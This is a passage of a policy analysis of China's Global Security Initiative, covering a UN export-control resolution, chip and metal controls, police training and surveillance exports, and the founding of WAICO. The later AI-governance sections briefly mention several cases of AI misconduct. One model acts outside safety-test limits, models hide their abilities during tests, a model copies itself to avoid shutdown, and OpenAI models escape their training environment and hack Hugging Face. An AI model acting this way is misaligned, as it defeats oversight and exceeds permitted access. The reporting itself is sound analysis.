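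The list of sponsors also grew, from the 27 countries named in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) to 35 in 2024, counting China and the State of Palestine. Russia, Pakistan and Cuba sponsored both versions. Algeria, Chad, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Vanuatu sponsored only the 2021 version but still voted for the 2024 one.

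### Who voted which way

The UN General Assembly First Committee's report *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) records how each country voted in 2024. Most of Africa, the Arab states, Central Asia and most of Southeast Asia voted yes, along with Russia and North Korea. All 27 members of the European Union voted no, as did the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. In Latin America, Brazil, Colombia and Peru voted yes, Argentina voted no, and Chile and Mexico abstained.

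The no votes closely match the membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Of these, 38 voted no, Russia and South Africa voted yes, and India and Mexico abstained. Governments that help run the controls evidently don't want the Assembly to call the controls unfair.

Relations with Beijing probably mattered too. Eleven UN members recognised Taiwan instead of the People's Republic at the time, and only one of them, Saint Kitts and Nevis, voted yes. Nauru switched recognition to Beijing in January 2024 and was sponsoring the resolution by October. General loyalties also seem to affect how many states vote no. The United Nations' *List of draft proposals 77th session* (2022) lists 52 no votes in the same committee on a Russian cyberspace resolution in 2022, very close to the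 number that opposes China's text.

Some countries voted differently on parts of the resolution than on the whole. Opponents forced a separate vote on the preamble's complaint about "undue and increasing restrictions", which was kept by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution as a whole. India voted against both that paragraph and the one on further talks, but abstained on the whole resolution.

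### The link to the Global Security Initiative

On 2 November 2026, after the committee's vote, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that carrying out the resolution was "one of the key directions" of China's work to implement the GSI. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) carried the statement, the ministry's clearest yet on how the two are related, in *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*. The GSI concept paper had already asked countries to carry out the 2021 version of the resolution in full. China's link to the GSI is more explicit here than for autonomous weapons or cyberspace, where it often has to be inferred from shared vocabulary.

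The statement shows how China classifies the resolution. It is much weaker evidence that the GSI led to the resolution, since the first version predates the initiative. The 2024 text mentions neither the GSI nor indivisible security. It also placed the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, which gave China an occasion to propose a new version regardless of what happened to the initiative. When Guo welcomed the final adoption a month after Mao's statement, he did not mention the GSI in the remarks Xinhua reported.

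The initiative might still have won votes for an older proposal. Support rose after 2022, as one would expect if governments that endorsed the GSI felt some obligation to back its priorities. But the United States also sharply tightened its chip controls in those years, which gave other countries their own reasons to worry about access. Endorsement also does not easily explain the yes votes of Singapore, whose prime minister had not endorsed the GSI, and Indonesia, which had only "taken note" of it.

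### How export controls work

Many goods that a weapons programme needs are also ordinary industrial products. For example, a vaccine maker may order a large steel fermenter, a tank for growing microbes that could also grow anthrax. In most exporting countries, the seller must check whether the fermenter is on an official control list and, if so, apply for a licence. Officials then look at the buyer, the stated purpose and the risk that someone will pass the equipment on. They may approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it on condition that the buyer accepts later checks.

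Four informal groups of supplier countries try to keep these lists similar, so that a buyer refused in Germany cannot simply order from Japan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and large drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers most of the rest, including electronics. None is a treaty. Members agree on lists and guidelines, which each government applies through its own laws and licensing decisions.

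China belongs to only one of the four main export control regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members never admitted it. When Chinese diplomats call for "inclusive" arrangements, they are partly referring to China's own exclusion. However, China has been a leading opponent of India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, arguing that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That objection is defensible, but it is also an argument for restricting membership.

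### American rules on advanced chips

Individual countries, rather than any of the four groups, imposed the controls that matter most to China today. On 7 October 2022, less than four weeks before the First Committee's second vote, the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules set technical thresholds, so ordinary chips for phones and cars remain available. They also cover some chips made outside the United States with American technology. China calls this kind of reach long-arm jurisdiction. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

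Wassenaar would have been a poor forum for such rules because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The chip controls are therefore a poor match for the preamble's complaint about restrictions imposed through "non-proliferation control arrangements" and a better match for its complaint about unilateral measures.

The Commerce Department justified the chip rules by pointing to weapons design, faster military decisions and surveillance that violates human rights. Under older controls, an official licensing a fermenter, for example, considers whether the particular buyer might misuse it, whereas the chip rules aim to hold back a whole country's most advanced computing, whoever the buyer is. This difference helps China's case. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible"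 in such technologies. To a Chinese official, this sounds much like the "absolute" advantage that China asks major powers to give up.

Washington has also made the security argument harder to believe. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, a condition that does not make the chip less useful to the PLA.

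### China's case and the opponents' reply

China argues that security and development depend on each other. Poverty and stagnation feed conflict, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in its concept paper of removing "the breeding ground for insecurity" through development. On this view, because technology drives development, a country that withholds civilian technology makes the world poorer and, eventually, less safe. Guo applied the argument to AI in December 2026, warning of a widening technological gap between North and South and of a "sci-tech iron curtain".

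The first steps of the argument are plausible, since a country without modern laboratories is worse at stopping epidemics, which may also harm its neighbours. But the argument is stronger for vaccines and water treatment than for the chips at the centre of the dispute, because few poor countries are held back mainly by a shortage of the world's fastest processors. Although China speaks for developing countries in opposing the chip rules, their main target is China itself, the world's second-largest economy.

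US export controls can also affect countries other than China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, partly to stop the chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. For a few months, governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America could see that a dispute between two great powers might limit their own data centres.

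Opponents of the resolution reply that non-proliferation controls make peaceful trade possible, and that the resolution wrongly presents the two as being in conflict. A German company can sell a fermenter abroad with some confidence because officials have checked the buyer. Without such checks, companies and governments would be more reluctant to sell sensitive goods. They also fear that a state with a secret weapons programme could quote the resolution whenever it was refused a licence, since nobody has defined an "undue" restriction.

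They have a further reason to distrust the preamble's preference for "universal" agreements. The countries that most need watching would help write the rules, and could block them in a body that works by consensus. The biological weapons treaty is meant to be universal but has no inspectors, so export licences are one of the few practical checks on who buys the equipment. This argument is strong for fermenters and missile parts but weaker for AI chips, where the United States aims to do much more than keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading.

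The resolution's first operative paragraph protects non-proliferation obligations, and a binding 2004 Security Council resolution already requires every state to have export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction. Opponents are probably right that China wants to weaken the standing of the supplier groups, but the text does not appear to loosen any control or require any government to grant an export licence.

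Chinese diplomats reason like the resolution's opponents when they distrust the country involved. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the First Committee that peaceful nuclear energy "must not be used as a cover" for proliferation. According to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), he then accused an unnamed country, clearly Japan, of storing large amounts of plutonium with "no credible civilian use" and asked for strict constraint. Japan says the plutonium is for its power stations, and it lets international inspectors monitor the stockpile. Li was asking other governments to look past a declared civilian purpose, as export-control officers do.

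### China's controls on metals

China dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and guided missiles. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against Chinese export quotas on them, which China had defended as a conservation measure. China now controls exports of these and other metals mainly through licences, which it defends on security grounds.

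The Chinese and American export control systems have come to resemble each other closely, as events in December 2024 show. On 2 December, the day the Assembly adopted the third version of the resolution, the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips, optics and ammunition, to the United States, the only country the ban named. Two years later Guo condemned governments that abuse export controls and keep adding restrictions aimed at other countries.

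In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In October 2025, China announced much broader rules. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This requirement closely resembles the American rule on foreign-made chips, and it is hard to reconcile with the GSI's criticism of long-arm jurisdiction. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, China suspended the October rules for a year, along with the ban on gallium and the other two metals.

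China's commerce ministry defended the rare earth controls by arguing that the metals have military uses, so controlling them serves peace and non-proliferation. It also said that the controls require licences rather than ban exports, that China would approve applications for civilian use, and that other countries have similar controls. On this view, the controls do not conflict with the resolution, because China opposes the abuse of export controls and its own are a proper use of them.

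The defence is consistent with the resolution, which lets each government judge its own restrictions, but the United States can give the same three answers about chips. The timing also weakens China's case, because a truce over tariffs did nothing to reduce any danger that foreign armies would use its gallium. The controls look more like bargaining tools. China may well consider them a fair response to American pressure, but that is not the justification it gives.

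### The draft list of AI technologies

China proposed extending its export controls to AI while it was asking the UN to condemn such controls. Sun announced the new version of the resolution on 8 October 2026. Eight days later, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The committee approved the resolution two weeks later.

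The draft contains large exemptions, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or published papers, and exports of open-source technology would have a simpler licensing process. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

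Because of these exemptions, the draft is easier to reconcile with the resolution than the rare earth rules are. A hospital in Kenya, which voted for the resolution in 2024, could download a Chinese model that is already public and adapt it to read X-rays. It could also pay to use a newer model online. The controls would affect it only if it wanted to install a restricted model on its own computers, perhaps because its patients' records are not allowed to leave the country.

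But online access provides less than the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" that the resolution defends. The hospital can use the model but does not receive a copy of it. The Chinese company can raise the price, change the system or cut the hospital off, and Beijing can order it to do so. American companies sell access to their closed models on much the same terms. In both cases, a developing country can use the most advanced AI only as long as a foreign company and its government allow it.

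## Police training and surveillance technology

Chinese instructors train foreign police officers, and Chinese companies sell cameras, facial recognition software and other surveillance equipment to the officers' governments. The concept paper promises the training but doesn't mention the equipment, although the police forum it names now includes a trade fair.

### The 5,000 training places

In its Global Security Initiative Concept Paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years for professionals who deal with "global security issues". It did not reserve these places for police, but it also supported a "global training system" for law enforcement officers.

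Police training alone well exceeds that rate. In September 2024 the police minister, Wang Xiaohong, praised the training of thousands of foreign officers over the previous year and promised places for 3,000 more over the next, according to The Standard's *Chinas police state goes global at surveillance conference*, an AFP report. Between the September 2025 forum and the end of August 2026, China ran more than 150 courses with over 3,000 trainees, according to the official newspaper Legal Daily. The subjects included forensics, counter-terrorism, drugs, online fraud and cybersecurity. The trainee total counts officers once for each course they attended.

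If police courses count towards the GSI's 5,000 training places, China has probably already met that pledge, but Legal Daily does not connect its yearly total with it. China has also offered to train 1,000 African police officers by September 2027, so a single Kenyan officer could count towards that target, the yearly total and the GSI pledge.

There is little sign that the GSI increased police training. In 2017 Xi told Interpol that China would train 20,000 officers from developing countries over five years, according to *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025). That was 4,000 a year, more than the latest reported total, though the pandemic probably disrupted the plan.

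### The Lianyungang forum

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, started the forum in 2015 in Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu province. Its original purpose was to protect Chinese-backed infrastructure along a rail route to Europe. Twelve Eurasian countries took part at first, and about 30 took part in 2018. The forum did not meet in 2019 or 2021.

The ministry revived the forum in 2022, after Xi announced the GSI, and renamed it the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum. The official host is now the China Friendship Association. It is formally a non-governmental organisation, but some researchers allege that it is a front for the ministry's intelligence work. The police minister still gives a keynote speech, and one of the ministry's research institutes runs the trade fair.

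| Year | Participants | Countries, regions and organisations | Companies at the fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,100 | 122 | 45 |
| 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 120 | 60 |
| 2026 | More than 2,100 invited | 139 | More than 100 |

Greitens and colleagues argue that the GSI is more than a new name for old policy, because China uses it to organise new security bodies and meetings. The forum supports their case, since it grew from a faltering regional meeting into a large global one under the initiative. They also counted 321 contacts between senior Chinese security officials and foreign counterparts from 2022 to 2025. This count is weaker evidence of the GSI's influence, because it began as China was emerging from pandemic isolation, when contacts would have risen anyway.

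The GSI was also more prominent at the forum in 2025 than in 2026. The title of assistant foreign minister Hong Lei's 2025 speech referred to implementing the GSI, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Hong Lei Attends the 2025 Conference* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 2026, Wang Xiaohong referred to Xi's "four global initiatives" together, according to 董 and 朱's *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会举行 王小洪出席并致辞* (2026).

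### AI as a threat and a police tool

Speakers in 2025 discussed AI mostly as a tool for criminals. According to Xinhua, Zhang Lixun, the Communist Party secretary of China's police university, warned that terrorists were using AI, drones and social media to spread extremism and plan attacks. At the fair, meanwhile, companies marketed AI-assisted facial recognition devices to police from developing countries (The Star, *AI-enhanced bodycams among advanced police gear China shows developing nations*, 2025).

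Exhibits at the 2026 fair included a national anti-fraud AI system and a humanoid robot that demonstrated fighting moves. The provincial newspaper Xinhua Daily described driverless patrol cars, robot dogs that can search narrow alleys, and a robotic guide dog that has a panoramic camera and an alarm button for blind users. One zone offered help with exporting equipment, and the organisers wanted to help Chinese companies expand abroad, according to Legal Daily.

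A visiting Brazilian police official called the robots "really impressive" and said that Brazilian officers were training in China (Global Times, *Foreign officials highlight China's growing role in global public security cooperation*, 2026).

*全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会凝聚治理合力* (李 and 朱, 2026) reports that the organisers planned to publish an initiative on common standards for public security, but gives only the document's title, not its contents. Such standards could limit how often a facial recognition system may misidentify people. They could also make it easier for police to buy Chinese equipment than foreign alternatives.

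### East Africa

The link between police training and the GSI is well documented in East Africa. In September 2024 Wang Xiaohong told the region's police leaders that his ministry would work with them to implement the initiative. In July 2025 Somali security officials finished a course in China under the GSI on law enforcement, internal security and border security, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research centre within the US Defense Department.

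Uganda's surveillance system predates the Global Security Initiative. Huawei provided a first camera network worth roughly $750,000, according to LSE (2022), and in 2019 Uganda ordered a $126 million facial recognition system from the company. That same year, American journalists reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan police spy on Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. Huawei denied the allegation.

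These deals came before the GSI, so the initiative cannot have caused them. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* describes the transfer of "smart city" technology as part of the security role that China seeks in Africa, especially through the GSI. For the Ugandan equipment, that link is asserted without documentation.

Later spending on surveillance technology is large, though researchers have not shown that the GSI increased it. Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network found that Uganda, Kenya, Nigeria and eight other countries had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems from China, including more than $470 million by Nigeria. The real total is higher, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), because governments keep some spending secret and two of the eleven published no figures.

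### Central Asia

Xi connected policing with the GSI more directly in Central Asia. At a summit in May 2023, he asked the region's five leaders to act on the initiative and resist foreign attempts to start "color revolutions", a term for popular uprisings that China and Russia often blame on the West. In the same speech, he offered help with law enforcement and cybersecurity. In April 2025, the five countries' foreign ministers said they were willing to implement the GSI.

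China and its neighbours founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) in 2001, whose counter-terrorism body has operated since 2004. At the SCO's 2022 summit, Xi offered to train 2,000 law enforcement personnel. Greitens and colleagues describe that offer as typical of the GSI, but it also continues two decades of similar cooperation.

There is less evidence on equipment. Uzbekistan received some of Huawei's most valuable foreign projects under Islam Karimov, who ruled until 2016, but these began long before the GSI, and Huawei's projects include ordinary telephone and internet networks as well as surveillance systems. Greitens and colleagues document police meetings, exercises and training in the region, but no sale of surveillance technology under the initiative.

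### What the exports do in recipient countries

The strongest study of the effects covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. The researchers measured four kinds of online repression: filtering websites, shutting down the internet, monitoring social media and arresting people for what they post. They used countries without such projects to predict how much repression each recipient would have had without one. They checked the predictions against the years before the project, then treated any later gap between predicted and actual repression as the project's effect.

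In autocracies with a Huawei project, the first three measures rose by 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests rose by about 10% of that gap. The study found no clear effect in democracies, where courts, journalists and campaigners can more easily stop misuse.

The researchers also tested other explanations and found that wider internet access, Chinese aid and Chinese weapons did not have the same effect. This makes it less likely that the experts who rated each country assumed that a Chinese presence meant more repression.

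But the study provides little evidence about cameras. Its four measures all concern the internet, and the projects it covers range from telephone networks to staff training. The data also end five years before Xi announced the GSI.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially after domestic unrest. An earlier version of the paper reported no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincide with wider declines in the quality of political institutions, but either could cause the other, since a government that already plans to suppress protests has a reason to buy cameras.

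The Huawei study found that autocracies were no more likely to receive projects once it accounted for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. The two results are compatible because almost every government wants cheap telephone networks, while facial recognition is particularly useful to rulers who fear protests. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis that compares surveillance exports with protest data, argues that researchers have substantially overstated China's export of digital repression.

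### Whose security comes first

Greitens and colleagues argue that police cooperation under the GSI spreads Xi's domestic doctrine of holistic national security, which puts the survival of the political system first. Police officials, unlike the concept paper, refer openly to "political security". In September 2026 Wang Xiaohong told Vietnam's public security minister that the two countries should protect political security together, according to 董 and 朱. The same day he promised to support stability in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021.

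Training could spread this doctrine through personal contact. An officer who studies in China may come to see peaceful protests as an early sign of disorder, and later buy software that finds the organisers. The Africa Center reports that some African critics fear such training will teach police and soldiers to serve a ruling party rather than the constitution.

However, Wang's language varied with his guest. Vietnam, like China, is run by a communist party, and 董 and 朱 do not report that he mentioned political security when he met Papua New Guinea's police minister. A course on DNA testing need not include political doctrine, and course titles do not show what instructors taught.

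Much of the cooperation targets crimes any government would want to stop. According to Legal Daily, China has worked with more than 30 countries against online fraud. In 2026 it joined American and Emirati police in an operation that closed nine scam centres and caught 276 suspects. At the 2025 forum, China also proposed an international alliance against such fraud, which it planned to launch at the next forum.

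Defenders of the exports reply that recipient governments ask for this help. At the 2024 forum, a South African police general told AFP that he wanted to see new technology his force could use, and an Ecuadorian colonel had come to arrange training. Governments can also refuse, as Pacific countries led by Fiji and Micronesia did in May 2022 when they rejected a regional agreement with China that included police training. Buyers can also get surveillance technology from American, European and Israeli companies.

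This is a good answer to the claim that China imposes its model, but a weaker one to the claim that the exports help rulers stay in power, because a government that wants to watch its opponents may be the most eager buyer, and those opponents have no say in the purchase. Finance also affects the choice of supplier. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, quotes the African researchers' finding that large Chinese loans are conditional on buying Chinese technology and services. Bulelani Jili, a specialist on these exports whom the Africa Center cites, recognises that African governments seek out the systems, and urges local regulators to supervise them more closely.

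### Security from AI and security through AI

In Chinese texts, "AI security" can also refer to the use of AI in policing. The concept paper uses the phrase to mean managing the risks of AI, while at the Lianyungang forum AI is a means of providing public security. The Chinese word for security is *anquan* in both cases.

Suppose a capital city connects 2,000 cameras to a facial recognition system. An engineer would call the system secure if hackers could not break into it, and safe if it rarely led police to arrest the wrong person. A police chief might say it provides security because it finds murderers. A president might value it because it also identifies everyone at an opposition rally. Better accuracy would make the system safer by the engineer's definition, but it would put people at the rally in more danger.

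The concept paper's AI clause does not specify whether such monitoring counts among the "potential security risks" that governments should prevent, and China's 2022 ethics paper leaves that decision to each government. A government could therefore endorse China's position on AI security while still using the cameras against its opponents.

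## China's proposals for an international AI body

In the GSI concept paper of February 2023, China called for "an international mechanism with broad participation" to manage the security risks of AI. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its main purpose is instead to help developing countries obtain and use AI, and it has no stated role in testing AI systems or investigating accidents.

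### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. The short, non-binding text makes eleven recommendations.

China wants "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", and it wants governments to manage AI by tier and category. It does not define the levels, say who would do the testing or explain what should happen to a system that fails. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes the act as having four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue for companies that break the rules.

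Under the same recommendation, developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The initiative includes no way to measure such control, so a company could claim to meet the requirement because it can switch off its servers, even if its model could first copy itself to other computers.

China names terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups as potential misusers of AI, without specifying what they might do with it. "Extreme forces" is a broad term, since Chinese regulations in Xinjiang treat face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism. In another recommendation, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

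China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It objects to technological monopolies and to "unilateral coercive measures" that create barriers or disrupt supply chains, a complaint that fits the American chip controls. It supports UN talks about "an international institution to govern AI", which goes further than the vague "mechanism" in the concept paper.

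Some of this language also appears in the GSI, but most of it is older:

| Demand in the 2023 AI initiative | In the GSI? | Earlier Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| "Common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" | Yes, first commitment | Xi's 2014 security concept |
| No interference in internal affairs | Yes, second commitment | 2002 position paper |
| Standards based on "broad consensus" | Yes, in nearly the same words | 2021 paper on military AI |
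| No "exclusive groups" | Similar to its criticism of blocs | 2022 paper on AI ethics |
| No "unilateral coercive measures" | Similar to its criticism of sanctions | 2021 peaceful uses resolution |
| Management by tier and category | No | 2021 and 2022 papers |
| Human control | No | 2021 and 2022 papers |

The initiative uses the same political vocabulary as the GSI and takes its technical advice from the two position papers on AI. Its text does not name the GSI, but China's foreign ministry presented the initiative as a way to carry out three of Xi's programmes, including the GSI.

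### The founding of WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. Officials were "stepping up preparations" by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of the other founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The conference opened the next day, and a vice-mayor called it China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

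Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, seven of them on 31 July, according to Fudan University. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a project that follows Chinese standard-setting for European standards bodies, lists all 37 members:

| Region | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
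| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

A centre linked to the Chinese government estimates that these countries account for nearly half of the world's land and population. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and every member of the European Union are not among them.

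Indonesia and Vietnam joined WAICO even though they had responded cautiously to the GSI. Both could expect practical benefits from membership, such as training and access to technology.

### What WAICO can and cannot do

According to SESEC's summary of the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. WAICO was still settling its leadership after the first 37 countries had joined.

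It has three work priorities. One is capacity building, through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Another is matching countries that need AI with suppliers, partly by encouraging open-source development. The third is supporting the UN's own work on AI and sustainable development.

None of the three priorities includes assessing the risks of particular models, collecting reports of accidents or verifying that members follow any rules. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists promoting safe and ethical AI as one of WAICO's general objectives. But a country could meet that aim by offering a course on AI ethics, without testing anything.

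The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows why the omission matters. The Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presents it as the world's largest open-source model, free for anyone to download. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists it among the models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests in 2026.

A Kenyan university might download such a model and find that it has broken into a neighbouring network. WAICO might have trained the university's engineers, but it has no office to receive their report, check for similar incidents elsewhere and warn the other 36 members.

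On the day it proposed WAICO, China published an action plan that asked countries to build systems for testing AI and to share information about threats. The Council could still add these tasks, since it may create working groups and subsidiary bodies. But SESEC notes that most members have limited technical abilities, so a testing programme would probably depend on Chinese experts, including for tests of Chinese models.

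WAICO is outside the UN, unlike the institution China supported in 2023. China's foreign ministry describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China could therefore choose its partners and place the headquarters in Shanghai without waiting for the United States to agree. SESEC traces WAICO to the 2023 AI initiative, not to the GSI, and the ministry's account of the signing does not mention the GSI.

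### China at the AI summits

In November 2023, at a meeting organised by Britain at Bletchley Park, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was China's clearest acceptance of extreme AI risk. The concept paper, published nine months earlier, did not mention this danger.

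China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministerial statement, in which governments promised to work on thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States were among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments.

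China signed three of the four main declarations, and the one it did not sign called for the most technical work on dangerous models. This single refusal is weak evidence that China wanted to avoid common limits on its companies, especially since Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, joined a separate set of company commitments in Seoul that also included risk thresholds.

China's attendance at the Bletchley summit is harder to reconcile with a strict rule against small groups, because Britain chose the guests and did not invite most countries. China's objection to the REAIM summits on military AI, that the UN should lead, would have applied to Bletchley too.

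### The UN panel and dialogue

At the UN, China and the United States initially supported each other's proposals. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In July the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States was one of its more than 140 co-sponsors. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody, according to the South China Morning Post.

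In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publish a yearly report. The dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy.

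The United States no longer supported the panel by the time the Assembly appointed its experts in February 2026. The US representative demanded a recorded vote and, "with sovereignty in mind", strongly objected to the panel, according to the United Nations. The Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to 2. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries with which China often negotiates, regretted the call for a vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

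The panel comes closer than WAICO to assessing risk. If many laboratories found that new models were concealing their abilities during tests, the panel could use its report to explain the evidence to governments with no AI specialists. But it reviews other people's research and does not inspect companies, so it could not obtain test results that a company kept secret.

### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

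Agreement at the UN broke down further in late November, when Russia brought a draft on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and covers support for the scientific panel and the dialogue. It states that AI should not become the privilege of a few countries or companies, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a Russian state media report. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

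Opponents mostly criticised the text and the process, not the idea of UN talks. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that Russia was trying to influence another UN process on digital policy before that process had begun substantive discussions. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural.

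Countries' votes did not simply follow their wealth or ties to China. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia, a founding member of WAICO, abstained because poor countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue.

China was not a co-sponsor. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Mills describes China as leading the push for UN rules. None of the three sources, Kommersant, EconoTimes and Mills, reports how China voted, so its vote and its reasons remain uncertain.

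The draft matches China's policy closely enough that China likely voted yes. But a yes vote would conflict with China's usual insistence on broad consensus, because 104 countries opposed the draft or abstained. Britain said the overall vote proved that the draft had no consensus.

### Legitimacy, speed and scrutiny

Supporters of putting the UN in charge point out that AI affects people everywhere, while a few countries make most of the decisions. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, as Mills notes. If a bank in Zambia uses an American or Chinese model to decide who gets a loan, Zambians have an interest in the rules for that model. Cuba argued before the November vote that developing countries need a real part in writing the rules as well as using the technology.

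Defenders of WAICO also argue that it offers help, while the United States imposes restrictions. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path of open-source technology and inclusive development with an American one centred on export controls. This overstates the difference, because China has proposed its own AI export controls and American companies also release open models.

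Critics reply that the UN is too slow. China called for UN talks on an AI institution in October 2023, and the Assembly appointed the scientific panel 28 months later. In that time, AI companies released several generations of models. The German Marshall Fund recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A yearly report would arrive too late to help contain such an incident.

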